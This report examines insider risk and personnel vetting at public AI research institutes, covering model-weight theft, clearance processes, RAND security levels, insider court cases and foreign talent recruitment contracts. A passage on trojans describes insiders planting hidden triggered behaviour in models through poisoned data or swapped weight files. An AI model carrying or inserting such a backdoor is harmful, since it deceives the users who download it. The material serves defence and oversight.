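# Insider risk and personnel vetting at publicly funded AI research institutes

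## Who works at a public AI institute and what vetting means there

Insider risk at a publicly funded AI research institute is the chance that someone with authorised access to its people, premises, systems or data causes harm through that access, on purpose or by mistake. These institutes are university laboratories, national supercomputing centres and government research bodies that work on AI largely with public money. Everyone with authorised access is an insider, including professors, systems administrators, doctoral students, researchers visiting for a summer and contractors who repair the cooling. In personnel vetting, an institute checks a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before granting access, and repeats the checks afterwards.

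Some of these institutes now store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warned in 2024 that an attacker who stole a model's weights would gain the product of the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, with almost nothing to restrain misuse. In this report, a weight-holding institute is a public research body that stores weights it has not released.

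Security professionals use the word "insider" in two ways, which causes confusion. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used to reserve it for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. In May 2023 it broadened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge, partly because its research pointed to unintentional harm. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, keep the narrower sense, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust. Calling a postdoc an insider is therefore an accusation in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it means only that she has authorised access. "Vetting" is also ambiguous. As CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk* points out, some people use it for the whole system of personnel security and others only for screening before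 employment.

### Four institutes and what they hold

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build the Apertus language model with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and release so much of it that there is very little left to steal. According to *Apertus*, an announcement on an open-source forum, the first release included the weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and documentation, all under a permissive licence. CSCS (2026) dates the latest version, Apertus 1.5, to 24 July 2026. There must still have been a gap between the end of training and release, when the new weights existed only on machines that project staff could reach. Anyone who stole them then would have gained only early access to weights that later became free to download.

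The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public body in Spain, has likewise published the weights of its Salamandra models.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, is at the other extreme. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. OpenAI sells access to these models and keeps their weights secret, so the arrangement puts a company's secret weights in a public laboratory's care. But Los Alamos has used security clearances for decades.

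Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' models before release. Developers normally keep the weights on their own servers and let the testers query the model. The institute's staff can therefore learn a good deal about unreleased systems without having the weights.

The awkward cases fall between an academic computing centre, such as CSCS in Lugano, and a weapons laboratory, such as Los Alamos. A university group might have a company's model weights under a research agreement, an open model it has retrained to behave dangerously for study, or a finished model it has judged unwise to release. Institutes seldom advertise such holdings. More people work around them than an organisation chart suggests. EPFL's *Apertus* describes a development team of specialised engineers and "a large number of researchers" from CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL. ETH Zurich runs CSCS, so the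 team presumably has two employers and two personnel offices.

### Why the doors are open

Researchers at public institutes build their careers on publication, so results that outsiders can't read count for little. The institutes also exist to train students, who learn by working on the real systems. They recruit from abroad because much of the field's talent is there. According to the National Science Foundation, people on temporary visas have for years earned more than half of new computer science doctorates in the United States, so a laboratory there that hired only citizens would exclude much of the field.

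President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985, after a long argument over Soviet use of American science. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government should classify the work. This policy, known as the fundamental research principle, leaves little room for unclassified work that the government still treats as secret.

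Unreleased weights fit the principle badly, because the definition of fundamental research depends on what researchers ordinarily share. A paper describing a model clearly qualifies, but a weights file that the institute has decided never to publish is harder to classify. An institute that relies on the principle to justify light vetting should check whether the principle covers what it is guarding.

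### Two ways in

A university laboratory usually advertises its posts openly and worldwide. A committee reads the applications, takes up two or three references and interviews a shortlist, mostly to judge the candidates' research ability. The personnel office confirms the successful candidate's right to work and sometimes their degree. If the candidate needs a visa, the immigration authorities run their own checks, which the laboratory doesn't see. Visitors often come in by a shorter route, in which a professor writes a letter of invitation and an administrator issues a badge and an account. Hiring can still take months, mostly because of the academic calendar and any visa application, but the laboratory's own checks may take a few days.

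A cleared defence contractor works under a different system. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States the employer sponsors the candidate, who fills in a long questionnaire about residence, money, relatives, foreign contacts and past conduct. Investigators check the answers against records and interviews. Adjudicators then decide whether the person is eligible. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts that agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, behind 85% of federal clearance decisions. In 2026 its officials gave an industry advisory committee these averages for contractors' first clearances, which the trade site ClearanceJobs reported:

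| Phase | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

More than half the wait comes after the investigation ends. Investigations take somewhat less time across the wider government workforce. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs American vetting reform, gives averages of 82 days for high-risk positions and 57 days for moderate-risk ones in April to June 2026. Those averages include every case. The council used to leave out the slowest tenth, and by that measure the average time for high-risk investigations fell from 157 days to 67 in three quarters.

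Older figures on how long security clearances take are suspect. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked seven agencies' records and found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials say they have since corrected the method.

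A preliminary determination lets someone begin work after a clean form, fingerprints and a few high-yield record checks, while the full investigation continues. About 80% of workers going through federal vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. In the spring quarter of 2026, the preliminary step took 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. These times are a more useful comparison for an institute than the 243-day figure, since a new postdoc could plausibly wait three weeks for access to a sensitive system while doing other work.

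The two systems differ most in what happens after the decision. A university normally doesn't check a researcher again, whereas cleared workers used to face a new investigation every five or ten years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which automated record checks run throughout their employment and prompt a human review when something turns up. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor workers are enrolled. The backlog of cases that needed an investigator to resolve an alert tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

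The government grants security clearances for access to classified information, so an institute whose model weights are unclassified has no basis for requesting them. American clearances also go almost exclusively to citizens, which would exclude a large share of the institute's students. The institute will therefore have to do most of any vetting itself.

### How trusted people come to cause harm

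Most harmful insiders become harmful only after they join, so a single check at the start is not enough. *Secure your team*, guidance from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), places insiders on a spectrum of intent, from careless and deceived people to planted agents.

Carelessness is the most common kind, according to the agency. It covers letting in a stranger with a fake pass, wrongly assuming a door has locked, and knowingly breaking a rule to get a job done, such as emailing sensitive files to a personal account to work from home. At an AI institute, a student might copy a checkpoint to a private cloud folder the night before a conference deadline, meaning no harm but still taking the weights outside the institute.

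Coercion means forcing an insider to help by threatening them or their family. An institute with staff from many countries has to take this seriously, because a government can put pressure on relatives who live within its reach. The coerced insider is also a victim, and is more likely to come forward if the institute has made clear that it will help.

When a foreign state recruits someone who has already been hired, the approach often looks like an ordinary job offer. NZSIS's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) describes a New Zealander who mentioned a security clearance on social media and drew the attention of a foreign state, which offered a lucrative contract through a cover company. The person suspected something was wrong but continued because the money was good. In another case, a government worker answered an online advertisement, took the second job without telling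 the employer, and passed insights to what turned out to be a foreign state. The agency classes the first person as influenced and the second as unwitting, but the approach was similar. Academics receive consulting offers regularly, and few would think to look up the company.

Employees can decide to steal without being recruited by an outsider. An engineer might join in good faith, fall out with a supervisor and copy the model weights before leaving for a rival. Joining in order to steal is much less common. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turned after joining, and Police Science's *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* cites a 2013 British government study in which deliberate infiltration accounted for 6% of insider incidents.

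That 6% is probably too low, because it counts only discovered incidents and a well-prepared infiltrator is especially likely to go undiscovered. CREST makes the general point that the number of known cases is a better measure of an organisation's ability to detect insiders than of the risk. The study is also 13 years old and did not cover AI laboratories. But even if the true share were several times higher, most harmful insiders would still have had nothing to hide when they were hired.

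### Measures before trust, during it and around it

Martin and Mercer offer a simple model of personnel security that takes this into account. It sorts protective measures into three interlocking groups.

Pre-trust measures are the checks an organisation makes before deciding to trust someone. They cover identity documents, criminal records, education and work history, and in some cases debts or known associations with hostile actors. Martin and Mercer break trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A records check can expose a lie on an application, which bears on integrity, but it provides much less evidence about whether a brilliant student will consistently follow the rules for handling data.

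In-trust measures apply once a person has access. Some are technical, such as software that flags unusual behaviour on a network or blocks large data transfers. Others depend on colleagues and managers, who need a confidential way to report a concern about someone and need to trust that the response will be sensible. CREST recommends starting with welfare, since most people who show signs of strain will never harm anyone and early help may remove the cause.

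Foundations are the capabilities that everything else depends on, chiefly governance and culture. At a public institute, that work begins with routine questions, such as who decides whether a visitor may use the cluster and who tells the system administrators when the visit ends. In a project that spans more than one employer, perhaps nobody does either.

A failure at the American government contractor Opexus involved all three groups. MacGlashing describes it in *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, though she has a commercial interest in the example because her employer sells software to prevent such failures. Opexus hired twin brothers as engineers in 2023 and 2024 although both had decade-old federal convictions for wire fraud and hacking the State Department. When it moved to dismiss them in February 2025, one still had a working account and used it to delete dozens of government databases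 within minutes. A better check at hiring would have found the convictions. Even without that check, a routine of closing accounts before dismissal meetings would have prevented the deletions.

Under this model, the ordinary academic route is nearly all pre-trust, and even that vetting is light. The clearance system does more at the start and also has a working in-trust stage. Martin and Mercer concede that there is limited evidence that many established personnel security practices work, so this comparison doesn't show that an institute should copy the clearance system's methods. The more modest case for spreading effort across all three groups is that people change after they are hired, and a check on their past cannot detect that.

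## Deciding what needs protecting and from whom

The damage an insider can do depends on what they can access. A doctoral student with access to an unreleased checkpoint could leave with the whole model, whereas an institute's published weights are already on the internet. An institute therefore needs an inventory of what it holds before it can decide whom to vet. For most AI institutes, the inventory has six entries: published weights, unreleased checkpoints, models on loan from companies, evaluation results, training code, and the know-how people carry in their heads.

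### What an insider could take or spoil

Once a model's weights are published, nobody needs to steal them. The danger comes before release, when someone with permission to change the files could tamper with a model that thousands of people will download. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst case, a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary tests and starts when the input contains a particular trigger. The report closes a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced in 2019. An insider could plant a trojan by adding poisoned examples to the training data, which takes planning, or by replacing the finished file with an altered one, which takes minutes.

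Finding a trojan afterwards is hard. Analysts can search the weights for statistical oddities, which is quick but works less well as models grow, or work backwards to the trigger, which needs a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues think the usual detection methods fail on today's large language models, and they call complete removal an unsolved problem. It makes more sense to limit who can alter the files, log every change and have a second person approve the final version. Many developers also publish a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users can confirm they have downloaded the file the developer released. A checksum gives no protection if an insider altered the file before the developer computed it. Vetting helps only by keeping ill-intentioned people out of the small group with write access. The threat is so far mostly a laboratory one, and the programme's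 researchers found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models in public repositories.

Unreleased checkpoints are the obvious target for theft, and copying them is quick. A 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights takes about 19 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit network connection and about two minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. A checkpoint saved partway through training is usually larger because it also stores the running averages that let training resume. In a common setup, the same model's checkpoint is roughly a terabyte and takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the extra data.

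Access limits protect checkpoints better than they protect anything else on the list. A checkpoint is stored in a known place, and most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs and read its outputs, which does not require permission to copy the weights. Vetting is then worth the effort for the few who keep that permission.

Weights that a company lends to an institute can be copied as quickly as the institute's own, but the company bears the loss. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither company could recover the copies. A lender aware of these leaks may well write its own conditions on staff and storage into the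 contract.

Some companies give institutes only query access to a model. An insider can't copy the weights, but can share a password or spend weeks collecting the model's answers to train an imitation. Individual accounts with usage caps reduce much of this risk, because bulk collection shows up in the logs.

A group that tests an unreleased model may end up with a list of prompts that get past the model's safeguards, or notes on how well it helps with hacking. Someone can photograph a page of these results with a phone and leave no trace on the network. The results tend to lose value once the developer fixes the weaknesses, so they may only have to stay secret for a few months. An institute can keep the detailed findings within the testing team and circulate a summary to everyone else. But the testers have to read the details, and no technical control can stop them from remembering what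 they read, so the institute depends heavily on choosing trustworthy testers.

Training code is often only a few megabytes of text, and researchers routinely copy it to their laptops for work. Restricting who can read it achieves little when dozens of people edit it and the institute may publish it anyway. However, passwords and access keys that programmers leave in the code do need protecting, because they can give someone access to the model weights.

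Anyone who can change the code can ruin a training run. Reese and colleagues cite a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training project, but disputed the reported scale of the damage. The case matters to institutes because they have many people at that career stage. Vetters would have had little to examine, because interns rarely have much of a record. Requiring a second person to review every change before it runs on the main cluster would have been more likely to prevent the interference.

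### Know-how

The last entry on the list is the hardest to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some are engineering systems too complicated for anyone to memorise, while others fit into a few sentences, and the short ones can be just as important. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that an insider could have given it away in a phone call or in small talk at a party.

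Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a training technique is useful only to people with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Those people, however, can use it in every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the core of this method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each of their later models easier to use.

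Know-how also loses value over time. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Many techniques will therefore soon be outdated or discovered by someone else.

Most of what a public institute knows does not need protecting. It publishes its methods on purpose, and its students take the rest with them to their next jobs, which is largely why governments fund it. The two narrow exceptions are information a company has given the institute in confidence and findings the institute has decided are too dangerous to publish. The practical way to protect these is to tell fewer people. Vetting can help the institute decide whom to tell, but neither measure can undo a disclosure.

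### Five classes of attacker

How much protection an item needs depends partly on who wants it. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class. A system at security level 3 should probably stop attackers of the third class.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
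|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less, but start with access) |
| 4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

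Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these the weight security levels. In July 2026 they added five insight security levels, which protect know-how against the same five classes of attacker. The new levels build on the old ones, partly because a stolen model can reveal how its makers built it. An organisation can still choose a different level for each, as in the report's example of weights at level 4 and know-how at level 2. Public institutes have good reason to protect know-how at a lower level than weights, since they make most of their methods public.

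The lower levels require little that a well-run computing centre doesn't already do. From weight level 2, weights stay on servers, never on laptops. At insight level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it, as an informal habit. Insight level 3 replaces this habit with formal compartments and lists of authorised people, and adds an insider-threat programme. Staff start to notice the burden at this level. Insight level 5 includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, which a university could hardly impose on its doctoral students.

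RAND places insiders in the third class, next to criminal syndicates, because defending against either takes a similar investment. That seems right for a disgruntled engineer acting alone. But a state that recruits the engineer can supply the money, planning and technical help of the fourth or fifth class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives at insight level 4, where the aim is to confine an operative to one compartment. They concede that operatives remain difficult to detect.

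A public institute probably can't defend itself at level 4. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that even private AI laboratories face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security, but the point is hard to dispute. Governments may not fill the gap either. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in July, in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

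Level 3 is a more realistic target for unreleased weights. If a state would spend a year and ten million dollars to get something an institute holds, stricter vetting is unlikely to protect it. The institute would do better to move it to a facility built for secrets or decline to hold it.

These levels rest on expert opinion. For the insight levels, RAND consulted 20 specialists, who judged which attacks were feasible and which defences would work, mainly with the leading AI companies in mind. Their ratings don't measure how often organisations at each level lose anything. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because those routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. That finding carries over easily to a university.

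### Insiders at AI companies

The fullest court record of an insider stealing AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said the thefts began while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded a company in China, told investors he could replicate Google's computing platform, and applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's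 government.

The documents described Google's chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers for training large models. Ding therefore stole written know-how, and the charges did not depend on the theft of model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He wrote that the evidence suggested Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but not that he meant to give it trade secrets (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial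 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the American government imposed sanctions on his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

A background check in 2019 could not have found a plan that Ding apparently formed in 2022. The signs appeared while he was working at Google, where he uploaded files to a personal account for 11 months and kept his outside company secret. If such an unsophisticated theft could go on that long at a company with Google's resources, an institute should not assume that it would notice one.

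The allegations in a more recent case at OpenAI remain unproven. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room, and the FBI later arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that office cameras showed him near the room half a dozen times although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

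Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that a judge agreed to release him on bond. His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation is unfinished. If the charge is true, the recorder was there to collect conversation. RAND's specialists worried about leaks through conversation, which limits on file access do not prevent.

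People can also keep leaking information after they leave. In a lawsuit described by Fortune (2026), Apple alleges that an engineer who moved to OpenAI's hardware division never returned a company laptop and had a close relationship with an Apple employee who kept sharing internal information. The case concerns consumer hardware, but a university that lets departing postdocs keep their laptops runs the same risk.

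### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

Some insiders are impostors from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among 44 ways of stealing know-how "candidate placement", in which an adversary gets its own person hired. The best-known impostors are North Korean IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, mostly to earn wages for their government. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme. She kept the employers' laptops running in her house so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme reached more than 300 companies and brought in about $17 million.

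KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, announced in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and had passed a background check by using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 noticed when the new hire's laptop began loading malicious software, and said it lost no data.

Vetting before access can do a lot to reduce this problem if it starts by confirming that the documents belong to the person presenting them. An institute whose students and staff turn up in person has an advantage. Its risk comes from remote contractors and from collaborators who receive a cluster account without meeting anyone at the institute.

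### Why the cases come from companies

All these insiders worked for companies, as did the former Tesla and Yahoo engineers whom Reese and colleagues mention as accused of stealing code. These cases don't show that public institutes are safe. A company with a valuable secret has security staff who might notice a theft and lawyers who will pursue it. An institute may never learn that someone copied a file, and if it does, it may let the person leave quietly to avoid a scandal.

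Trade secret law also limits which cases reach the courts. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which an institute might struggle to show if dozens of accounts could read a checkpoint. Until recently, few institutes had model weights worth stealing. The small number of recorded cases at public institutes could therefore mean that very few thefts occurred or that a fair number went unnoticed. An institute designing its vetting has to rely on evidence from companies, which pay better, monitor more and publish less.

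### An invented institute of 400 people

A hypothetical institute has 400 insiders: 180 employed researchers and engineers, 120 doctoral students and postdocs, 60 visitors, and 40 contractors and administrators. It keeps its unreleased model weights on a shared computing cluster, where 45 accounts can read them, but only 12 people need that access. The other 33 accounts might belong to students whose project has ended, visitors who have gone home, and staff who received broad permissions because that was easier to set up.

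By a rough calculation, those 33 accounts raise the chance of at least one incident of misuse in a year from 1.2% to about 4.4%. This assumes that each account independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being misused, either by its owner or by someone who has stolen the password. The chance of an incident is then 1 − 0.999¹² with 12 accounts and 1 − 0.999⁴⁵ with 45. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, but the ratio between the two results would be nearly the same for any similarly small figure.

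Closing the surplus accounts removes nearly three-quarters of the risk without anyone having to look into a colleague's finances or family. To reduce the risk as much by vetting alone, the institute would have to identify and exclude about three-quarters of the future offenders among the account holders.

Cutting access to the weights from 400 people to 12 could reduce risk by more or less than estimated. The reduction could be larger because forgotten accounts may be easier for outsiders to break into, or smaller because the 12 people who remain know the weights best and could do the most with them. The other 388 insiders would no longer have an ordinary way to copy the weights, though some would still hear about the work from colleagues.

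## Judging a foreign talent recruitment contract

An institute that has limited access to its model weights to 12 people still has to consider what those 12 agree to do for others. Any of them may get an offer from a foreign talent recruitment program, through which a foreign state pays or honours researchers to work for its institutions. Many of these offers are harmless. The risky ones contain terms such as a duty to hide the post from the researcher's main employer, which the institute can often find by reading the contract.

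### Who recruits and what they pay

Recruiting scientists from abroad is normal government policy. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Professorship gives a university up to €5 million over five years to hire a leading researcher from another country, and some of the awards are for AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €500 million package to draw researchers to Europe. South Korea's KAIST, a public science university, gave visiting professorships to two American professors and a NASA scientist, according to Asia Economy's *KAIST Appoints Three World-Renowned Scholars as Distinguished Visiting Professors*.

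China has run such schemes since at least 1994, largely because so many of its best students went abroad and stayed. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) lists seven of them. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and aimed to bring back 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55. A branch for researchers under 40, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010 and took in 3,535 people.

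The Communist Party oversees the plan through a working group that draws on at least 16 government agencies, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Hunting the Phoenix*, which summarises research by ASPI, an Australian think tank. ASPI also counted 600 recruitment stations outside China. But the recruit mostly deals with a university. Under the Young Thousand Talents rules described in CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment*, an employer in China picks a candidate and applies to the programme on that person's behalf. The researcher therefore signs with an employer, and the paperwork may look much like that for any other academic appointment.

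A Young Thousand Talents recruit received a one-off, tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about £60,000) and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*. Most of the money was for setting up a laboratory.

Recruiters look for people whose expertise is easy to see, which includes almost any researcher who publishes. Khang (2025), who works for a private intelligence company, told a congressional commission that visible skill in a field on China's published list of priority technologies greatly increases a person's chance of being approached.

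### From Thousand Talents to Qiming

The Thousand Talents Plan grew well past its first target. A US Senate subcommittee's staff report put the number of recruits at more than 7,000 by 2017. American investigators were interested in the plan by then, and in late 2018 Chinese officials started deleting references to it from the internet.

Recruitment continued under other names. Reuters reported in August 2023 that the main replacement was Qiming, a programme run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The ministry did not publish the names of recruits, and central government websites did not mention the programme. The report was mainly about chip engineers, so it is only indirect evidence about AI recruitment.

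Chinese cities and districts also recruit. DTEX's *The Persistence of China's Talent System* describes local plans whose names have never appeared on a Western screening list, and some application forms that ask for intellectual property. DTEX has a reason to stress the danger because it sells insider-risk software, but its point about names is practical. Searching CVs for "Thousand Talents" will now find very little, so an institute should ask about every paid or honorary post abroad, whatever the programme is called.

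Current evidence on AI researchers suggests that recruitment from abroad explains only a small part of China's progress. Carnegie China, a branch of an American think tank, traced the careers of more than 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. But 57% of the 2025 group had taken their first degree in China, and more of those graduates now stay. Chinese recruiters have had little success with people already in the United States, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher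 had moved the other way.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked or studied at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. The ten included the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, so a small number of departures can matter a good deal. The figures don't include how many of the ten had talent programme funding, or how many of the 87 had a part-time contract in China. Part-time contracts are the bigger security worry for an institute, because the researcher keeps the access that they would lose by leaving for China.

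### The American definition

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" in wording that is useful even to an institute outside the United States. Under the definition, which is in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a programme is malign only if it meets both a test of the contract's terms and a test of the sponsor.

A contract meets the sponsor part if the sponsor is a country of concern or an entity based in one. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any that the Secretary of State adds. A sponsor elsewhere counts only if the Defense Department has put the institution or programme on the 1286 list, which Congress ordered in 2018. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the CCP criticises the department for listing only a small fraction of China's known talent programmes. That gap matters less than it seems to, because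 any university in China meets the sponsor part whether or not it is on the list.

For the terms part, the researcher must get something of value in return for at least one of nine things. The payment can be cash, research funding, free travel, a promise of future pay or merely an honorific title. The nine things are:

1. passing on, without authorisation, intellectual property, data or other nonpublic information that an American entity owns or that federal money helped to develop
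2. having to recruit others into the programme
3. setting up a laboratory or company, or taking a job, in breach of the terms of a federal research award
4. being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
5. having less capacity to carry out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially duplicates it
6. having to win grants from the sponsoring government, with the foreign institution as recipient
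7. having to leave the home institution or the federal funder out of acknowledgments, against their rules
8. having to hide the arrangement from the employer or the federal funder
9. having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the terms of a federal award

Unreleased weights that an American university owns are nonpublic information, so a contract that pays someone to hand them over meets the first item. Several other items depend on a federal award, because a researcher without one can't breach its terms. The items on secrecy, recruiting and termination don't depend on an award.

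The terms also count if the contract or other documents state them only indirectly, so a reviewer has to see any side letters. The University of California's *How to Identify a Non-U.S. Talent Recruitment Program* warns that an agreement may be verbal and that the university will not ordinarily be a party to it. The researcher's employer may therefore never see a written contract unless it asks for one.

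Ordinary academic contact mostly falls outside the rules. PolicyRisk's *Title 42* summarises exceptions for scholarly talks, open conferences and advising foreign students. These exceptions do not apply if an institution or programme on the 1286 list funds or runs the activity. University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* adds sabbaticals and visiting posts that do not conflict with the funder's interests. The definition does not depend on the researcher's nationality. Congress also told agencies to apply these rules without targeting people for their race, ethnicity or national origin.

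### Two invented contracts

Suppose an associate professor at an American public institute has a federal grant to study how language models learn, and is one of the few people who can copy the institute's unreleased weights. A Chinese university that is not on the 1286 list offers her one of two possible contracts.

Under the laboratory contract, she would spend three months a year in China for five years. She would be paid 800,000 yuan a year and get 6 million yuan to set up a laboratory that continues her current project. The university would own "all results obtained during the term". She would have to bring two researchers from her present group into the programme, tell nobody at home about the agreement, and get the university's written consent to leave early.

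The lecture contract would pay her 40,000 yuan and cover her flights to teach a two-week summer course on published work. Either side could cancel with 30 days' notice, and the contract would take effect only after her institute approved it in writing.

| Item in the definition | Laboratory contract | Lecture contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transfer | Probably: "all results" would include work her institute owns | No: published work only |
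| Recruiting others | Yes: two researchers | No |
| Laboratory or job in breach of an award | Depends on her grant's terms | No |
| No way out | Yes, if the university can refuse consent freely | No: 30 days' notice |
| Duplicate or reduced work | Yes: the same project | No |
| Winning foreign grants | No | No |
| Missing acknowledgments | No | No |
| Secrecy | Yes | No: the institute must approve |
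| Conflict that breaks award terms | Probably: three hidden months a year | No, if her grant allows the time away |

Both contracts meet the sponsor part, because the university is in China. The laboratory contract also meets several of the nine items, though only one is needed. If the professor persuaded the university to drop the secrecy clause, the contract would still be malign because of the recruiting clause. The lecture contract meets none of the nine items, so it is not malign.

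She should still report it. Harvard's *Guidance on Identifying Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2025) turns the definition into a series of yes-or-no questions, and people whose programme is not malign must still follow the university's disclosure policy. The University of California requires advance approval to join or apply to any foreign talent programme.

The intellectual property clause takes the most judgement. A university that pays for a laboratory normally expects to own its results. But this clause covers "all results obtained during the term", and the term includes the nine months a year she spends at home. The institute could ask for a narrower clause that covers only work done in China with the university's money. Even then, with two laboratories working on the same project, it would be hard to say where an idea came from.

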